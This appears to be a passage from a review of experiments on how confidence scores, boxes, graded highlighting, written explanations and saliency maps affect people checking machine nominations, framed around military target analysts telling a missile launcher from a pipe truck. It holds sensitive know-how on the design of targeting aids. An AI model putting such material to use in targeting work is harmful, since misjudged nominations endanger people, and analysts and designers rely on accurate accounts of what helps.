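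The scores brought no major gain in hits, false alarms or d′. The only hint of a difference was that analysts made slightly fewer false alarms with the plain ellipses, and this was only borderline significant. The analysts did respond to the scores. They marked fewer targets and fewer distractors as the scores fell, so they were changing their criterion from object to object, as Setter and colleagues had predicted.

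The study nevertheless maintains there are valid reasons to expect scores to improve performance in "real life". These probably include Setter and colleagues' argument, described earlier, that analysts gain by relaxing their standards only for high-scoring objects.

An invented example can test this argument. Suppose the software nominates 100 launchers and 100 pipe trucks, and the analyst's own d′ is 1.2 with a neutral criterion. The software gives high scores to 70 of the launchers and 20 of the trucks, and low scores to the rest. The analyst then lowers the criterion for high scores and raises it for low ones, by whatever amounts maximize correct decisions.

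| | Launchers accepted | Trucks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 73 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Scores that separate launchers from trucks | 79 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Uninformative scores, used in the same way | 68 of 100 | 37 of 100 |

The second row supports the argument, because the analyst accepts more launchers and fewer trucks overall. However, the analyst now accepts 13 of the 20 trucks with high scores, instead of 5 or 6. In the third row, the software gives high scores to half of the launchers and half of the trucks. The analyst behaves in the same way but does worse than with no scores. Scores therefore won't necessarily help analysts just because analysts respond to them.

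The example also assumes that the score adds something to what the analyst can see. Setter and colleagues expected a system's confidence to be correlated with the quality of each object's image, but an analyst can see that an image is blurred and has probably already allowed for it. If the analyst and the software rely on the same bright line of steel, an analyst who accepts more readily because of a high score is counting that line twice, as with the shared intercepts described earlier. A score is more useful if it draws on something the analyst can't easily judge, such as a comparison with thousands of radar images taken from the same angle.

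The best reason to expect scores to help more in the field is that analysts there have more nominations to check. An analyst who has time to examine 15 objects in a scene does not need a score to decide which to check, but an analyst with hundreds of nominations might. But field conditions such as snow can also make the scores worse. The Haifa experiment neither confirms nor refutes the argument that scores help more when there are more nominations, and with 12 analysts it could have missed a moderate gain.

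### Cueing a missile launcher

Boxes can affect people's confidence even when they carry no score. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman asked 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. They saw the same 180 images with and without boxes. A detection algorithm chose where to place the four boxes in each image.

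Every image also contained a communications van and a truck carrying an air compressor. The truck was meant to be mistaken for the launcher, which it resembled in size, number of axles and engine position. The volunteers clicked on the object they thought was the launcher, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

Participants found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without boxes. Average d′ was 1.8 in both conditions, and the boxes didn't make participants faster. Only their confidence rose, from 4.1 without boxes to 4.4 with them. See and colleagues treat this as a benefit, since operators need to be confident in their decisions. But extra confidence without extra accuracy is a risk for an analyst who has to reject wrong nominations.

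The averages hide large differences between images.

| Position of the four boxes | Launcher found | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 4.1 |
| All four on background | 71% | 3.9 |
| Launcher, truck and two on background | 80% | 4.7 |
| Launcher, truck, van and one on background | 88% | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that having only wrong boxes is worse than having no boxes. Their figures support this, but the comparison mixes the effect of the boxes with the difficulty of the images. The 71% comes from the 60 images in which the algorithm boxed no vehicle, while the 79% is an average over all 180. Images the algorithm got wrong may also have been harder for people. In open terrain, the volunteers found the launcher every time when all four boxes were wrong, and 95% of the time without boxes, so the images probably differed in difficulty.

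The most worrying results for target review come from the site with scattered bushes and pines. When boxes marked both the launcher and the similar truck, the volunteers found the launcher in only 53% of the images there, with an average confidence of 4.3. Without boxes, they found it in 63%, with an average confidence of 3.1. The same caution about the images applies, but two plausible boxes may have made people more confident without helping them choose between the vehicles.

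Every image contained a launcher, so participants could not answer that there was none. The experiment therefore measures whether people choose the right object, not whether they can reject the only object nominated, as target analysts often must.

See and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may have been too poor to help, as it boxed the launcher in only two-thirds of the images and put three or four boxes in the wrong place. Earlier research they review supports this explanation. In a simulated radar mission by Jauer and colleagues, crews designated the right target 67% of the time both without cues and with cues that included three false alarms per image. They did so 90% of the time when the cues included one false alarm per image and 93% when they included none.

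They also describe two experiments in which an aid displayed a confidence rating. In the first, by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, people searched for targets among black silhouettes in a noisy scene and could call up more information about each object the aid had marked. One version gave the closest match from a set of known targets, another added a confidence rating, and a third listed the three closest matches in order. The list of three produced the best performance when the aid's false alarm rate was 10% and the worst when it was 40%. Most participants said they would prefer the version with the confidence rating under time pressure, but this does not show that the rating improved their decisions.

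In the second experiment, Entin and Entin used only the version with the rating. People found more targets and made fewer errors with the aid than without it, but took about 25% longer. Since the match and the rating always appeared together, the rating may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### Graded highlighting in satellite images

A box is either present or absent, so a region that scores just above the threshold looks as suspicious as one that scores 99%. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tried showing the score as a shade of colour. In their first experiments, people looked for handwritten 2s in a grid of digits. A simulated classifier made the likely 2s darker and the other digits paler. Even with quite weak classifiers, people found the 2s faster with graded shades than with only two.

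The researchers then had online workers look for McDonald's restaurants in real satellite images of American towns. A neural network scored each part of the image. The graded display tinted the image red, more strongly where the score was higher. The other display drew red boxes where the score was above 50%. Each image contained at most one restaurant but usually had about six boxes, so most boxes were wrong.

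In the first satellite experiment, every image contained a restaurant, and 84 people kept clicking until they found it. They made an average of 7.6 wrong clicks per image without highlighting, 6.1 with boxes and 3.6 with the tint. In the second, 90 people could also answer that the image contained no restaurant. They found 44% of the restaurants without highlighting, 63% with boxes and 71% with the tint. A buzzer sounded after each wrong click in both experiments, so people could try the next likely place.

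In the third satellite experiment, another 90 people had to commit to one answer before learning whether it was right. This was closer to target review, where analysts get no immediate feedback. They found 18% of the restaurants without highlighting, 29% with boxes and 34% with the tint. The pooled d′ values were 1.90, 2.49 and 2.70. The network alone had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2, so people with highlighting did better than either the network or people without help. The tint's advantage over boxes in d′ was only marginally significant (p = 0.057), and each person saw only 12 images with each display.

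This is the clearest gain in sensitivity in any of these experiments, but the published figures do not settle whether highlighting made people better or worse at rejecting an ordinary building. Kneusel and Mozer write that both kinds of highlighting led people to pick a wrong location more often in images without a restaurant, but their d′ values suggest the opposite. With the boxes, detection rose from 18% to 29%, which accounts for only 0.36 of the 0.59 gain in d′. The rest would require fewer false positives.

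The tint may have helped where the Haifa scores did not because the tasks were very different. A novice searching a whole neighbourhood for one roof needs to know where to look, and Kneusel and Mozer suspect that graded colour works by guiding attention. The Haifa analysts already knew how to read radar images, and the plain ellipses had drawn their attention to the marked objects. Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would benefit from the tint, and cite a large study of practising radiologists in which computer-aided detection did not improve the accuracy of mammography, although laboratory studies had found such aids effective.

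### Friend or foe

In combat identification experiments, participants decide within seconds whether a figure is an enemy. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29, excluding the others for reasons including discomfort and drowsiness. In each trial, a virtual soldier in camouflage walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The camouflage pattern ranged from clearly friendly to clearly enemy, with mixtures in between.

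The display always put a box around the approaching figure. In some blocks it also estimated how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots that gave a frequency, such as 8 out of 10. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The researchers had predicted that the estimates would make soldiers more accurate and the dots would work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The error rate depended on what the soldiers could see, rising from 30% for figures that started nearby to 40% for distant ones.

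The estimates did seem to change one kind of decision, whether to call a clearly dressed figure an enemy. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about doing so, and their "enemy" calls were wrong less often than their "friendly" calls. The researchers attribute this caution to training that teaches soldiers to avoid friendly fire. Both kinds of estimate removed the caution when the figure started far away, but soldiers remained cautious with all three displays when it started nearby.

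| Clearly dressed figures that started 75 m away | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

The change came entirely from worse "enemy" calls, and the "friendly" calls hardly improved. In terms of target nominations, the soldiers accepted more wrong targets. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the box alone (6 to 34%) and for the dots (20 to 47%) overlap. The interval printed for the bar does not contain the bar's average of 39%, so one of those numbers must be a misprint.

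Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see, but the estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so they often decided before the estimate had much time to improve. An image analyst could face the same problem if a small or blurred object is hard for both the analyst and the detector to identify.

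The task encouraged soldiers to respond quickly by showing points on the screen and including a small chance that the enemy would fire and end the trial. The average response time in the team's previous version was 15.7 seconds. A slower review might give people time to notice that the estimate was unstable, so this experiment is better evidence about quick decisions than about those of an analyst with several minutes per image.

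A Canadian experiment suggests that people change their criterion when the evidence is doubtful, even without a machine score. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, asked people to shoot enemies and spare friends in a first-person simulation, and varied how reliably appearance or behaviour distinguished the two. The uncertainty did not affect sensitivity. Participants became slightly readier to shoot when some enemies had uncertain features, and much more reluctant when some friends did. The result is only indirectly relevant to scores, but it suggests that the criterion shifts in Haifa were an ordinary reaction to uncertainty.

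### Low scores for unfamiliar objects

A detector can give our pipe truck a high score because no label on the detector's list fits the truck better. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues have tested how people work with models designed to avoid this error. Engineers train such a model on images of its normal categories and of other things, so that it learns to give the other things low scores.

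*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, compared people's impressions of a better-calibrated model and an ordinary one. The 130 online participants had 15 seconds to check each page of 15 pictures that a model had labelled "cat" or "dog". About three labels on each page were wrong. A green border meant a confidence score of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant a lower score. The ordinary model showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. Participants who worked with the better-calibrated model wrote that it was accurate when confident more than four times as often as those who worked with the ordinary model. Meyers and colleagues also cite experiments by Alarcon and colleagues in which people performed better and decided faster with a calibrated model.

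These results support the use of scores, but this study of people's impressions used only pictures of cats and dogs, so it did not test unfamiliar objects. Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested these in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. Their 130 online participants had 18 seconds to check each page of 15 pictures, five of which had wrong labels. The wrong labels were all on cats and dogs for one group, and on animals the model had no label for, such as squirrels, for the other. All the wrong labels had yellow borders in both groups.

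The researchers expected people to do better when the yellow borders marked unfamiliar animals, because the reason for the low score would be easier to understand. Participants in that group said they understood the model better, and they corrected each error about half a second faster. But they rejected slightly fewer wrong labels, correcting an average of 4.25 out of 5 (85%) compared with 4.57 (91%). Harris and colleagues suggest that people may have become complacent, but also warn that such a small difference could be spurious.

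Both groups saw the borders, so the experiment can't show how much the low scores helped. The borders were also much more informative than real scores would be, since every wrong label had a yellow border. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, two-fifths of those with the lowest score were right, and an analyst who rejected them all would lose 80 real targets. Some participants checked every picture because they did not trust the model. This used up the time the borders could have saved, but with real scores, checking every picture would be the only way to catch a wrong label with a green border.

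The method could help with the pipe truck if engineers include enough ordinary vehicles among the extra training images. The analyst would still have a harder job than the participants did, because a person can see at once that a squirrel labelled "cat" is a mistake, while a pipe truck still looks like a launcher on radar. The low score, shown by a yellow border, would give the analyst a reason to doubt the label but would not identify the object.

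## What people do with an explanation

Unlike a score, an explanation might give the analyst something to check. For the pipe truck, the screen could add "long cylinder on the rear deck, vehicle parked beside a track". The analyst could look for both features and would find them, because both also fit a truck carrying pipes.

In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people spot the machine's errors, and have often made them more willing to accept its answers. The exceptions are mostly cases where the explanation gave people something they could check themselves.

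### Explanations compared with a score alone

In many early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, but Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the machines in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the machine's help, while the machine alone was right 87% of the time. Almost any push towards accepting the machine's answers would therefore have raised people's accuracy, as with the deliberately inflated scores described earlier.

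Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the machine's accuracy to people's. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 four-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people without help were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

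About 100 people did each version of each task. One group worked alone, another saw the machine's answer and confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Highlights the words that most favour the machine's answer | Gives a short written argument for the machine's answer |
| Top two answers | Also highlights words that favour the opposite answer | Also gives an argument for the machine's second choice |
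| Adaptive | Explains one answer when the score is high, two when it is low | Same rule |

Software chose the highlighted words in most versions, but in one version a researcher picked the most convincing phrase for each answer. For the LSAT questions, a researcher shortened the explanations in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style. So when the machine was wrong, people read an argument as polished as those for its right answers.

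On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the machine's answer and score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the top answer. No explanation improved accuracy significantly over the answer and score alone on any task. The effect of explaining the top answer, calculated from the published test results, was −0.17 standard deviations for beer reviews, +0.17 for book reviews and +0.06 for the LSAT. The average is +0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to +0.18. For beer reviews, an effect at either end of that interval would change accuracy by about one percentage point.

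The explanations tended to help when the machine was right and hurt when it was wrong, except on book reviews. Each review had only two possible answers, so a person who did worse on the machine's errors was accepting more of them. Total accuracy can hide this. If the machine gives 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, accepting 94% of the right answers instead of 92% makes up for rejecting only 60% of the wrong ones instead of 70%.

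Explaining the machine's top answer improved people's performance by 5% on the book reviews it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors without help and so learned to distrust the machine. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. Every participant learned after each item whether they had been right, feedback that target analysts usually do not get.

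Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the researcher's explanations useful, compared with 38% for the software's, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Few people seem to have used explanations to look for errors. When participants described how they had used the machine, 42% mentioned using the explanation. Only 5% said they had used it to check the machine's reasoning, and 9% said they had used it to read faster.

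### Why an explanation might persuade or help

People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Someone who gives reasons usually knows more than someone who doesn't, so an explanation could raise trust regardless of its content. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations persuaded listeners even when the explanations were wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is a machine that determines whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who doubts the answer has to solve the maze, but if the machine also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. For many hard problems in computer science, finding a solution likewise takes far longer than checking one.

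The check is better at confirming the machine's answer than at refuting it. A valid path proves that the machine was right that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none. Likewise, a bad argument for "launcher" is a reason to look again, but the object may still be a launcher.

The third account concerns effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments Fok and Weld cite, propose that people weigh the cost of checking an answer against its value. They found that explanations reduced overreliance on hard tasks, where checking without help takes the most work. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

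chance that the answer is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose catching a wrong nomination is worth an hour of the analyst's time. A nomination with a calibrated score of 87% has a 13% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worthwhile if the check takes less than 7.8 minutes. If checking takes 15 minutes with a plain box and 5 minutes with a good explanation, the explanation makes the check worthwhile. At a score of 95% the limit is 3 minutes, so the analyst would still accept the nomination unchecked.

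The accounts make different predictions about wrong advice.

| Account | Explanation that is hard to check | Explanation that is easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | People accept more wrong answers | People accept more wrong answers |
| Verification | People get no better at rejecting wrong answers | People reject more wrong answers |
| Effort | Little change | People reject more wrong answers if checking was slow before, otherwise little change |

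More than one account can be true. An explanation may persuade people who only glance at it and help those who check it.

### Which explanations people can check

Fok and Weld applied their idea to 29 published results, some of them from the same paper. In 21, people with explanations did not outperform both the machine alone and people alone. Most of those explanations showed which features had influenced the machine, for example by highlighting words or listing the weight given to a defendant's age. In five others, people with explanations outperformed both, and Fok and Weld judge that those explanations let people verify the machine's answer. The tasks included mazes, trivia and questions answered from Wikipedia. In the last three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, people with explanations outperformed both, but so did people given only the machine's answer and score.

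This is a count of experiments, so a small one matters as much as a large one, and it does not estimate how much explanations help. The results were also already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. A stricter test would have independent judges decide this before anyone ran the experiments. Finally, a person working with a machine can outperform both the person alone and the machine alone by accepting more right answers, without rejecting more wrong ones.

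The distinction still helps with our truck. "Long cylinder on the rear deck" describes what influenced the detector, but the analyst can confirm that the cylinder is there without learning whether it is a launch tube. "Tube raised to vertical in the 06:40 image" describes something that a load of pipes would not do. The analyst could check that earlier image. If the tube is not raised, the explanation is wrong, and the analyst has good reason to doubt the label.

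Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation accurately describes the machine's reasoning. They make one exception, for explanations that show the machine used something obviously irrelevant. For example, the analyst should know if the detector picked the truck because of the farm track. But they warn that people often find it easier to explain away such a mismatch than to act on it.

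### Whether people read explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on data such as grades, credits and debts. For each of 15 predictions, they answered, saw the machine's answer with or without an explanation, and answered again. The machine was right 73% of the time, and nobody learned which answers were correct.

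In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In all of those cases, the machine's answer matched the person's first answer. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their second answer when the machine's answer matched their first as when it didn't.

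This is a problem for target review because if the truck already looks like a launcher to the analyst, the machine's label confirms that impression and the analyst has little reason to read further. The explanation may get the least attention when the analyst and the detector have made the same mistake. However, the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and an analyst who would miss a strange sentence in a long text might still notice a reason in the explanation that contradicts the picture.

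When the machine disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right. If it was wrong, they switched 34% of the time, abandoning a correct answer. The rates were very different for some groups who read the explanation as text.

| | Switched when the machine was right | Switched when it was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all displays | 48% | 34% | 0.4 |
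| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% | 0.1 |
| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

People without AI experience who read text accepted nearly as much wrong advice as right advice. Spillner and colleagues did not test these group differences for significance and describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

The form of the explanation seemed to matter even when its content stayed the same. Highlighting, a bar chart and a written text all showed how much each fact about the student had influenced the machine. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the chart by about 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. This fits the idea that an explanation persuades people by seeming competent. But people also spent longer on the texts and charts, so they may have taken in more of them.

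Another weakness of the comparison is that the machine changed between rounds, which could account for some of the difference. The text and chart came from the second round, in which a real statistical model made the predictions. The highlighting and the display without an explanation came from the first round, in which the researchers had scripted the machine's answers and worked backwards to produce the highlights. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 for the text.

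### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a reason for almost any answer, so explanations are easy to add to a display. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three experiments that tested such explanations on university students. The results for pictures and for text were very different.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the machine's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer after seeing the machine's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

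| | Alone | After the machine's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the machine's answer, though their confidence barely changed. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. When the machine was wrong and students had initially disagreed with it, they were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest effect.

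A second experiment used harder puzzles and split 100 students into groups of 20, each with a different display. The machine was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who saw a written explanation accepted 84% of its right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the machine's probabilities for every possible answer accepted 76% and corrected 38%. The difference in corrections was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

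The third experiment used ten LSAT questions, with ChatGPT-5 as the machine and 80 students in four groups. The machine was again right on six of the ten.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
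| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of the machine's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They were the only group to score higher than the machine's 60%. They still corrected only 47.5% of its errors, though they may have rejected more, because a correction required choosing the right answer as well as rejecting the machine's.

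The difference between the tasks may come from how easily people can check the explanations. An LSAT question is a written argument, so a reader can compare each step of a written explanation with the question. With the visual puzzles, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes before checking them. If so, a written reason might be easier to check against the transcript of an intercepted call than against a radar image. But the experiments also used different models and students, so the type of task may not be the only cause.

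The scores were also less useful on the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help students find the errors. Although the explanations beat these scores, they might not beat scores with better resolution.

The expert's explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may have helped less because a person who argues for an answer they know is wrong will try to make the argument convincing, which leaves the reader fewer errors to catch. A language model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer may leave the faulty step visible in its explanation.

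If so, it matters whether the explanation contains the reasoning that led to the answer. Sun (2026) calls this property faithfulness in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. This could easily happen in a targeting display. If a detector chooses the label "missile launcher" and a separate language model then writes the reason, the explanation comes from a model that did not choose the label. It may make a good case for a launcher from a picture of a pipe truck, with no faulty step for the analyst to find.

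### Reasons tied to specific evidence

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each human team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 82% afterwards.

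For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. The wrong answer had the higher score, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can spot the error in the explanation, because the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

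Teams switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. An AI system may be more likely to cite the right clue when its answer is correct.

In the tournaments, teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, but the rate rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. The 1.7% can't be compared directly with the 34% in Spillner and colleagues' study because it includes questions on which the AI systems supported the team's answer, while the 34% covers only cases where the machine disagreed.

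The players also judged explanations partly by features that had little to do with whether the answer was right. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each predicted whether the AI answer was correct and whether the players chose it. The best predictors of a correct answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation dealt with the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). More superficial features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity to the question's wording (66%), predicted the players' choices. Only one feature, how well the evidence in the question supported the explanation, was among the six best predictors of both.

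Evidence in an explanation can mislead an analyst who does not check it. A display that cites "radar pass 2, intercept 14" looks better supported than one that says "probable launcher", even if the intercept doesn't mention a launcher. The display should let the analyst open the intercept from the explanation, because an analyst who has to search for it may accept the citation without reading the intercept.

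### Explaining the machine's doubts

The explanations described so far mostly give reasons for the machine's answer. When the confidence score was low, Bansal and colleagues' adaptive display also gave reasons for the machine's second choice, which gave people grounds to disagree. The cut-off was the median score, about 89% for both sets of reviews. The machine was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the cut-off and 18 of the 25 below it, so seven of its eight errors were among the reviews where people saw reasons for both answers.

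People agreed with the machine less often on low-scoring items when they saw both sides, but their overall accuracy did not improve. This can happen if the second argument only makes people more cautious. For example, if they reject an extra 10% of all items in the lower half, whether right or wrong, they catch 0.7 more errors but lose 1.8 right answers. An analyst might still want to see both sides if accepting a wrong nomination is at least 2.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

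The one error above the cut-off is harder to deal with, because the display showed only reasons for the machine's answer. It would also show only those reasons for a pipe truck scored at 95%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a machine could sometimes show reasons against its own answer, even when the person agrees with it.

A display could also show where the doubt comes from. Sun's thesis includes a method for explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdict. For our truck, such an explanation might read: "Cylinder shape also fits a load of pipes. Only one viewing angle." This would give the analyst a specific question to answer and a reason to request a second image. It could also make the analyst more cautious about everything, as hedged answers did in the research described earlier.

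### Experiments with intelligence professionals

Most of these participants were students, crowd workers or trivia players. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) tested people who do intelligence work. Hood works for NGA and did the research as a fellow at the National Intelligence University. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the machine's advice was more "explainable", and when they could choose how much explanation to see.

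In the experiment on explainability, 75 analysts with a background in imagery intelligence agreed to take part and 47 finished. They had an average of eight years' experience. Each counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, some of which also contained similar cars, such as hatchbacks. Two analysts had counted the cars beforehand to establish the correct answers. They agreed on 92% and settled the rest by discussion.

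One group saw a single number from the machine, such as "4". The other saw a table of statistics for six models, each with its own count. In the sample display, the counts were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24. The analysts learned to find the best model by the lowest values on two measures of how well each model fitted its data. Hood calls the table version "high explainability".

The table gave the analysts no way to check the count against the image, such as marks on the cars or labels for the ones that might be hatchbacks. In Fok and Weld's terms, it described the machine's calculations without helping anyone verify the result.

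The machine's advice was also useless by design. Hood drew its counts at random around the correct number, so they were right on average but unrelated to the truth in any one image. The analysts who saw the table were more accurate but didn't follow the advice any more closely, so better use of the advice can't explain their accuracy. They may have been more accurate because the six counts disagreed. An analyst who sees estimates from 4 to 26 has good reason to count the cars, while one who sees only "4" may start from that number and adjust it. If so, the table helped by showing the disagreement, which a much simpler display could also do.

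In the second experiment, analysts and editors from the intelligence agencies counted errors in passages of text, with advice from a similar machine. Some could choose between the single number and the table, while others were assigned one. Those who could choose were more accurate, whichever version they picked. This suggests that control over the display may matter more than the amount of explanation in it. However, the task differs from judging a nomination, because a count can be slightly too high or too low, while an analyst must either accept or reject the label "launcher".

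Hood also ran two experiments in which 260 online participants acted as film executives and decided whether to produce films based on invented posters. The machine gave its advice either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"), and for some participants the form changed between the practice round and the real one. Among participants whom the experiment had led to feel inexpert, those who saw the form change accepted more of the advice. The result was weak in the first experiment (p = 0.07), but a similar pattern appeared in the second. Because the advice was neither objectively right nor wrong, the experiments measured only acceptance, not accuracy. They suggest testing whether a software update that changes only the wording of a target display's advice makes less confident analysts accept more nominations, a check that engineers could easily overlook.

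## What highlighted regions and reference images do in overhead imagery

An image detector usually can't explain its label in writing. Displays instead use an overlay called a saliency map to mark the parts of the picture that most influenced the label, or they show reference images of known objects beside the new one. For the pipe truck, the map would probably show red over the pipes, and the reference images would probably be of launchers.

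Saliency maps have helped people notice when a detector relies on something irrelevant, such as the background, but have rarely helped them decide whether a particular image is labeled correctly. In one comparison, reference images helped people with everyday objects but hindered them with objects that are hard to tell apart. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs.

### How a saliency map is computed

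The simplest maps use gradients. If the network gives the truck a logit of 3.0 for "missile launcher", and brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise that to 3.02, the gradient for that pixel is 0.02 divided by 0.01, or 2. Software can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, and the display then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

A gradient only measures the effect of a small change. If the pipes are already so bright that extra brightness makes no difference, their gradients are near zero even though the label depends on them. A method called integrated gradients therefore starts from a blank image and changes it in small steps into the real one. For a pixel with brightness x in the real image and b in the blank one,

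contribution = (x − b) × average gradient along the way

The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the launcher's logits for the two images. Perturbation methods work without gradients by covering part of the image, running the network again and recording how far the score falls.

The most popular method is Grad-CAM, which Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found in 57% of the 68 user studies she reviewed. It works on the network's later layers, which hold a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. If y is the launcher's logit, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells, then

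αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ is the average gradient for pattern k, so it measures how much the launcher's logit would rise if that pattern were stronger. The second line adds up the weighted patterns in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero. Here is an invented example with three patterns and four cells.

| Pattern and weight for "launcher" | Cab | Rear deck | Track | Field |
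|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bright lines (0.5) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxy corners (0.2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rough ground (−0.3) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Value on the map | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The display would show strong red over the rear deck, faint red over the cab and nothing elsewhere.

The grids in real networks are coarse. ResNet-50, a common network, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A vehicle that covers a few hundred pixels of a radar image is about 20 pixels across and could fit inside one cell. Even if the software first enlarges a patch 64 pixels wide to fill the network's input, the vehicle spans only about two cells. The software then stretches and smooths the grid over the picture, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

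### Why a map over the right vehicle does not show that the label is right

Software can draw a map for any label on the list, including the wrong ones. Suppose the weights for "tank" in our example are 0.1, 0.6 and −0.1. The tank map then has 1.8 over the cab, 1.0 over the rear deck and zero elsewhere. It covers the truck and avoids the field, just as the launcher map does, so an analyst who saw it with the label "tank" would have no reason to object. The software can't draw a "pipe truck" map for comparison, because that label is not on the list.

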